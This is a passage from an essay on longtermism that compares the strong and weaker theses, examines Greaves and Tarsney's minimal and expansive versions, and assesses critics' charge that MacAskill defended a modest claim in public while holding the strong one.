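If we measure priorities by expected lives saved per dollar, longtermism is true and strong longtermism false only if longtermist spending does between perhaps half as much good as bednets and several times as much, which is a fairly narrow range. The paper's estimates for AI safety alone run from 0.001 to a trillion lives per $100. Someone unsure where the truth lies on that scale should think it probably falls outside the narrow range, which would make the two theses either both true or both false.

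People who do not measure priorities in this way can more easily accept the weaker thesis while rejecting the strong one. Someone who gives extra weight to the present generation, or who refuses to let tiny probabilities settle a decision, might reject the strong thesis however large the estimates become. They could still think that protecting the future is one of society's main tasks.

### Minimal and expansive longtermism

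Versions of strong longtermism differ greatly in how much they claim. Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case for it supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the view that it is extremely important, for the sake of the far future, that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism goes further.

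| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only reducing existential risks from technology | A very wide variety |
| Decisions in which the far future matters most | Perhaps only a few, such as unrestricted giving and career choice | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Resources the future could absorb before the thesis stops being true | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | More than 50% of world GDP |

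Greaves and Tarsney find two fairly promising additions to the standard list of interventions: investing money for philanthropists to use much later, and helping humanity settle space. They are less persuaded by faster economic growth, because living standards on Earth will probably level off and growth now would only get us there sooner. They are very uncertain about improving moral values or political institutions, which huge numbers of people have been trying to do for thousands of years in competing directions. MacAskill gives two chapters of *What We Owe the Future* to moral change and the locking-in of values. In this respect, his defense of the weaker thesis is more expansive than a minimal longtermist's defense of the strong one.

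The number of decisions matters because a view that covers everyday decisions is much harder to believe. A transport minister planning a bus network can't give the budget to AI safety, and a person choosing breakfast has no comparable option. Greaves and Tarsney consider an argument that the far future matters most even in these decisions. A nutritious breakfast makes someone slightly more productive, which slightly raises economic growth, which probably has some effect on the long-run future. Because the future is so large, even this tiny effect might outweigh the taste of the food. They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive, since it works only if the future is astronomically more important than the present, while the standard case needs it to be only a few times more important.

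The amount of resources depends on the same question. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a world that can spend money only on reducing existential risk and on present consumption. It now spends 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk. Both kinds of spending have logarithmic returns, so when spending on either one doubles, the value of an extra dollar spent on it halves.

Suppose first that an extra dollar for existential risk does ten times as much good as an extra dollar for someone living on $500 a year. Spending on existential risk could then grow tenfold, to 0.01% of output, before an extra dollar did equal good in either use. Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take 4% of output, so the two kinds of spending balance at a ratio of one to 400. The best division of all the world's output keeps that ratio, with about 0.25% going to existential risk.

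If the advantage is 10,000 to one, the balance is at 10% and 4%. The best division gives about 71% of output to existential risk and leaves each person around $3,570 a year. Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists think the advantage is ten to one or less and others think it is 10,000 to one or more, and they think the evidence is compatible with both views.

The paper's own figures are nearer the upper end. On the lowest population estimate and the main assumptions, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as bednets. If that advantage held for existential risk in general, and bednets did about as much good as extra income for the poorest, then under the same model about half of world output would go to reducing existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney call the case for logarithmic returns "far from conclusive", and returns may fall much faster. But anyone who accepts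 the paper's estimates and expects the strong thesis to require little has to believe that returns do fall much faster.

Devoting a large share of resources to the long-term future need not make life bleak. Greaves and Tarsney describe one society in which most people work on preventing catastrophes, live on rice and beans, and go without healthcare or the arts. In another, direct work on existential risk soon reaches its limits, and the best protection for the future is good government and a free, prosperous and well-educated population. They think the first society is somewhat less plausible, because people would burn out or rebel. Even if it were the best outcome, people might have no duty to bring it about.

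### What the weaker thesis asks of society

In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, MacAskill guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on protecting future generations. He did not say what the right share would be, but said he would be "a very happy man" if it were 1%. That figure is within the range Greaves and Tarsney give for minimal longtermism. Defenders of the weaker thesis and of the strong one could therefore ask a government for the same budget.

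The weaker thesis could also imply devoting more resources to the long-term future. If a society had five key priorities and divided its resources equally among them, the long-term future would receive 20%, ten times the upper figure for minimal longtermism. "Strong" refers to how the long-term future compares with other uses of the next dollar, not to how much should be spent on it in total.

Plant doubts that the weaker thesis would change much. The book's practical priorities include AI, pandemics, war and liberal values, all of which we already have reasons to care about. MacAskill says, for example, that the health benefits of cleaner air would justify rapid decarbonisation even without any long-term benefits. However, spending on the same priorities could still grow. A tenfold increase, from 0.1% to 1%, would transform small fields such as AI safety, but it is difficult to call this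 a moral revolution when most people would hardly notice it in their own lives.

The published reply argues that longtermism would be revolutionary. Its author imagines a society in which schools teach longtermism, everyone chooses a career on longtermist principles, and almost all machine-learning researchers work on making AI safe. The author's reason is that "the whole future" is at stake. But a society that puts the far future first in nearly every decision has adopted the strong thesis in its expansive form, so the reply does not show that the weaker thesis would change society much.

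## Did the authors retreat from the strong thesis?

Some critics suspect that MacAskill defends the weaker thesis in public because it is easy to defend, while he and other longtermists go on acting on the strong one. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey. A person who wants to make a bold claim (the bailey) defends a modest one (the motte) when challenged, then returns to the bold claim as if the defence had covered both.

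The commenter ishaan used the term in August 2019, under MacAskill's post on the word "longtermism". They were worried by the bold claim that some particular kind of work on the far future does more good than the alternatives. That claim is not quite strong longtermism, but later critics made the same complaint about the strong thesis itself.

In *The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Reich and Manuali make the complaint without using the term. They argue that if MacAskill accepts strong longtermism, he holds a radical view that few readers would share, but if he accepts only the weaker view, his conclusions are common sense, because concern for people alive today is enough reason to prevent extinction and make AI safe. They conclude that "branding and PR concerns" drove him, and that the strong view is hidden in the book. They draw on the work of Émile Torres,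 a longstanding critic of the movement. In *Selling "longtermism"*, Torres (2022) argues that MacAskill chose the weaker definition "essentially, for marketing reasons".

A retreat could mean that Greaves and MacAskill stopped believing the strong thesis, that they gave the name "longtermism" to a weaker view, or that they still believed the strong thesis but defended a weaker one to general readers. The evidence for each is different.

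### The change of name

MacAskill changed his definition of "longtermism" in July 2019 and publicly explained why. This was two months before he and Greaves released their paper and more than a year before critics attacked it in late 2020, so he can't have been retreating from those attacks.

The strong thesis also kept its own name and defence. Both the 2019 and 2021 versions of the paper present it as going further than longtermism. MacAskill made the same distinction in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), where he called strong longtermism "the stronger claim".

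Torres is right that MacAskill was thinking about how people would receive the word. But people who name a movement usually think about this, and doing so would mislead only if the name concealed what they were arguing for.

### What MacAskill says he believes

In August 2021 a post on the effective altruism forum, *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, urged the movement to give the near and long term roughly equal weight. It named Toby Ord and MacAskill as typical defenders of the strong view, and both objected in the comments.

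Ord wrote that he didn't think he was a proponent of strong longtermism "at all", at least as the earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper defined it, but he was happy to call himself a longtermist in a looser sense. MacAskill added that his next book would not defend or promote the strong view either. It would argue that influencing the long-term future is "among the key moral priorities of our time", which is almost the wording he settled on three months later. The post's author apologised for misrepresenting him, corrected the text, and said others in the movement had the same impression.

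In their replies, Ord was describing his own view, while MacAskill was describing a book. The author seems to have taken both replies as statements of belief, but MacAskill didn't say in his that he thought the strong thesis was false.

In the same year, MacAskill defended the strong thesis in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a chapter he wrote with Greaves and Elliott Thornley for *The Long View*, a collection of essays on policy and philanthropy. The three argue first for longtermism and then for strong longtermism, which they call "a further claim". They write that they believe the strong view has practical implications for individuals, charities and governments, and that we should give little weight to short-run benefits when we decide what to do.

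The chapter makes the case with simple arithmetic. A $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids might halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If we expect 100 trillion future people, that reduction is equivalent to saving 50 million lives, at $400 each. The best short-term charities save about one life for every £2,500.

Greaves and colleagues then argue that such work is a duty. You may have no obligation to ruin your clothes by wading into a pond for a child's football, but you must wade in if the child is drowning, because much more is at stake and you still sacrifice little. They think our choice about the long-term future is more like the second case.

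In the August 2021 discussion, a commenter defended the paper on strong longtermism by saying that it only set out a philosophical position and was not meant as advice about what to do, all things considered. That may be true of the paper, but it is harder to believe of this chapter, which tells readers they are "morally required" to take up longtermist work.

A year later, MacAskill said he was sympathetic to the strong thesis and thought it "more likely than not" to be true. He was speaking to Spencer Greenberg, the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, in *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today*, an interview released on 8 September 2022. Torres's article, published two days later, attributes similar words, "sympathetic" and "probably right", to the 2019 post. Those words are not in the post as it stood after the November 2021 edit, but the interview supports Torres's main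 point that MacAskill had not given up the belief.

### His doubts, and how he would act on them

MacAskill told Greenberg that his biggest reason for doubt was how little we know about both morality and the world. Further research might show that there is no predictable way to reduce extinction risk or to guide future values over long periods, which would undermine the weaker thesis too.

Another possibility is that civilisation faces some yearly risk of extinction that nobody can remove. MacAskill gave the example of 0.1% a year, at which humanity would last about 1,000 years on average, rather than millions. At ten billion lives per century, that is 10^11 future lives, a thousandth of the lowest estimate in the 2021 paper. On the paper's main assumptions, AI safety would then do about four times as much good as bednets, instead of 4,000 times. The strong thesis would become doubtful, but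 the long-term future could easily remain one of several priorities.

His last doubt was about ethics. The argument for strong longtermism seemed to him consequentialist in flavour, though he did not think it required consequentialism. Perhaps, he said, ethics is about acting virtuously, respecting constraints and treating people fairly, and the idea of an impartial good that we should all increase makes no sense. In that case, much of the motivation for the strong thesis might disappear, though other arguments could still support the weaker one.

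In an 80,000 Hours interview the month before, he had raised a more general worry. Probability theory dates from the 17th century, and population ethics became a field only in the 1980s. If ideas this recent can change what we think our top priorities are, we may still be missing others that would change them again. He also did not know how much society could spend on the long-term future before the argument for spending more stopped working; it might be 50% of its resources, 10%, or even 1%. So even if he was right to lean towards the strong thesis, he did not know whether it was what Greaves and Tarsney call minimal or expansive.

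Greenberg asked what followed from this uncertainty. MacAskill favoured more research, both on whether longtermism is true and on what it implies. He also wanted to build resources that would be useful even if priorities changed, including a larger effective altruism movement of careful, cooperative people. And he preferred projects that look good on many assumptions to projects that look best on one, and gave preventing war between great powers as an example of the first kind.

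He didn't think people should put everything into the option with the highest estimated value. An ideal reasoner might do that, but our estimates are crude and tend to exaggerate differences. If a rough calculation makes one cause look ten times better than another, the true advantage is probably smaller. This approach is a cautious way to act on a thesis he thought was probably true, and it leads to much the same projects as the weaker thesis.

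### Greaves, and more recent statements

Greaves has given no public reason for changing her framing, and it isn't clear that she changed it. She did not write *What We Owe the Future*. She put her name to the statements of belief in the 2021 chapter, and she still defends the strong thesis in her 2025 chapter with MacAskill. She and Tarsney have examined how far that thesis extends, which is a way of refining it. Unlike MacAskill, she does not appear to have said how likely she thinks the thesis is to be true.

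MacAskill also co-wrote the 2025 chapter, but its argument dates from several years earlier, so it is weaker evidence of his present confidence than a new statement would be. In a later interview, Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he gives two reasons for working on pandemics, nuclear war and AI. One is that the benefit to people alive today may rival that of bednets, though it is more uncertain. The other is that an irreversible catastrophe would harm all future generations, which he calls "a special reason to focus on these problems". He does not rank this reason above every other, so the wording fits the weaker thesis.

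By 2026 he was working at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. He told 80,000 Hours that the character that companies give their AI systems already matters because these systems advise millions of people, and may set a precedent for the character of superintelligence. Someone could do this work out of concern for either the next decade or the next million years, and neither interview shows whether he still thinks the strong thesis is more likely than not.

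### A different claim for general readers

The clearest change is in the book. In January 2020, MacAskill told Wiblin that the book, which already had the working title "What We Owe the Future", would argue for "the overwhelming importance of future generations". This is close to what he had called *very* strong longtermism six months earlier. By August 2021 he was planning to defend only the weakest of the three views. He was still describing a much bolder book after the 2019 renaming, so the renaming doesn't explain the book's thesis.

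In the 2020 interview he also described testing the book's argument on a speaking tour. Everyone in the audience rated, from one to seven, how much they had known beforehand and how convincing they found the talk. He focused on the people who had known least. About half of them rated the talk six or seven, and he thought he might have raised this to 60% by trying different versions.

MacAskill said he was also finding out what he was comfortable saying on stage, though a critic could call the exercise market research. Sometimes MacAskill thought he believed something, but noticed as he said it that he did not believe it enough to tell a room full of people. The interview does not show which of these considerations later changed the book, or whether the critics of late 2020 had any influence.

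In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave two reasons for defending the weaker thesis in *What We Owe the Future*. First, he said society spends so little on the long-term future that both theses recommend spending more, so for now the choice between them "doesn't really make any difference". Second, he felt very confident of the weaker thesis, but the strong one was much more controversial, and he was "less happy to stand up in public and defend" it.

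The practical reason holds for a government deciding whether to raise its spending from 0.1% to 1%, but not for a donor with $100 choosing between bednets and AI safety. The strong thesis favours AI safety, while the weaker one leaves the choice open. Reich and Manuali emphasise this difference, and they are right that it matters to anyone who cares about global poverty.

His point about confidence is a better answer to their dilemma. A person who is 60% sure of a bold claim and 95% sure of a modest one can honestly write a book defending only the modest one. But MacAskill had already defended the bold claim in public. In the 2021 chapter, written for readers interested in policy, he and his two co-authors expressed much less doubt than he did in the 2022 interviews. He may have become less sure, or he may always have had these doubts and left them out of a short, co-authored chapter.

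There is other evidence that MacAskill adapts his books to their readers. He told 80,000 Hours that *Doing Good Better* (2015), his earlier book on effective altruism, would have covered a broader range of causes if it had fully represented his and his colleagues' views. His publishers had not wanted much on animals because they feared it would make the book "too weird".

Torres suspects something similar about digital minds, meaning conscious beings that exist as software. The 2021 paper allows for as many as 10^45 of them in the Milky Way, but *What We Owe the Future* barely mentions them. MacAskill told a reader on Reddit that he had wanted to discuss them but ran out of space. Torres guesses that he feared the subject would put people off. This may be true, but the omission has little bearing on the strong thesis, because Greaves and MacAskill think the thesis holds even on the paper's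 lowest population estimate, which leaves out digital minds.

Reich and Manuali also point to the deleted passage about short-run effects as "tie-breakers". They report that MacAskill told a journalist he and Greaves had feared it was misleading, which they do not count as a philosophical reason for deleting it. But a philosopher has good reason to remove a passage that misleads readers about a thesis.

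According to Reich and Manuali, MacAskill defines both views in an appendix and says that he is defending only the weaker one, so a careful reader can learn that the strong view exists. But they say he does not explain why he left it aside, and a reader who hasn't heard the interviews could easily miss that he thinks it is probably true. He could have answered most of this complaint with a sentence in the first chapter.

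### How publicity blurred the two claims

The London School of Economics hosted MacAskill in May 2023 for an event called *What We Owe the Future*. Its web page describes his argument as the proposal that positively influencing the future is "the moral priority of our time". He uses these words in the book's appendix to define strong longtermism, so the page attributes to the book a thesis that the appendix sets aside.

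Critics made the same mistake. In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach write that MacAskill has been using the book to popularise the idea that humanity's fate "should be our top moral priority". They also complain that longtermism's dubious implications are easy to hide behind admirable sentiments. There would have been much less to hide if the book had openly called the future our top priority.

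Descriptions like these make the book sound bolder than it is, whereas a motte and bailey depends on making a bold view sound modest. MacAskill is partly responsible for the confusion, since he chose two definitions that differ by a single word. But he did not exploit it in his interviews. When Greenberg summarised longtermism as the idea that the future may matter a lot more than the present, MacAskill separated the two theses and said the book defended the weaker one.

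### Does the strong thesis guide what longtermists do?

The charge also requires that people act on the bolder claim. In the discussion under *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, one commenter denied that any leading researcher wanted the movement to follow strong longtermism alone, and said that even its most committed longtermists typically wanted about 20% of resources to go to near-term causes. Another cited a survey in which the movement's leaders compared the value of a dollar given to each of its main funds. Most would not say that a dollar did even 100 times as much good in one fund as in another.

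Other commenters disagreed. One thought longtermist work might be about 1,000 times as cost-effective as near-term work, and supported near-term work mainly because it attracted people to the movement and improved their skills. Another said the main reason not to focus entirely on the long term was the movement's implicit promises to the outside world. Without those promises, this commenter would have given much lower priority to nearly everything else. The post's author, who had just withdrawn the claim about Ord and MacAskill, added a note that several commenters explicitly embraced the strong view.

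So the strong thesis did guide some people in the movement, and the survey may understate this. One respondent explained that they had not given an extremely large difference because work on other causes also leads to more longtermist work. This is not enough to show that MacAskill used a motte and bailey, since he is not responsible for every claim that other longtermists make. But someone who joined the movement because of the book's modest thesis could find that some members valued work on global poverty mainly as a way to recruit people to work on the far future.
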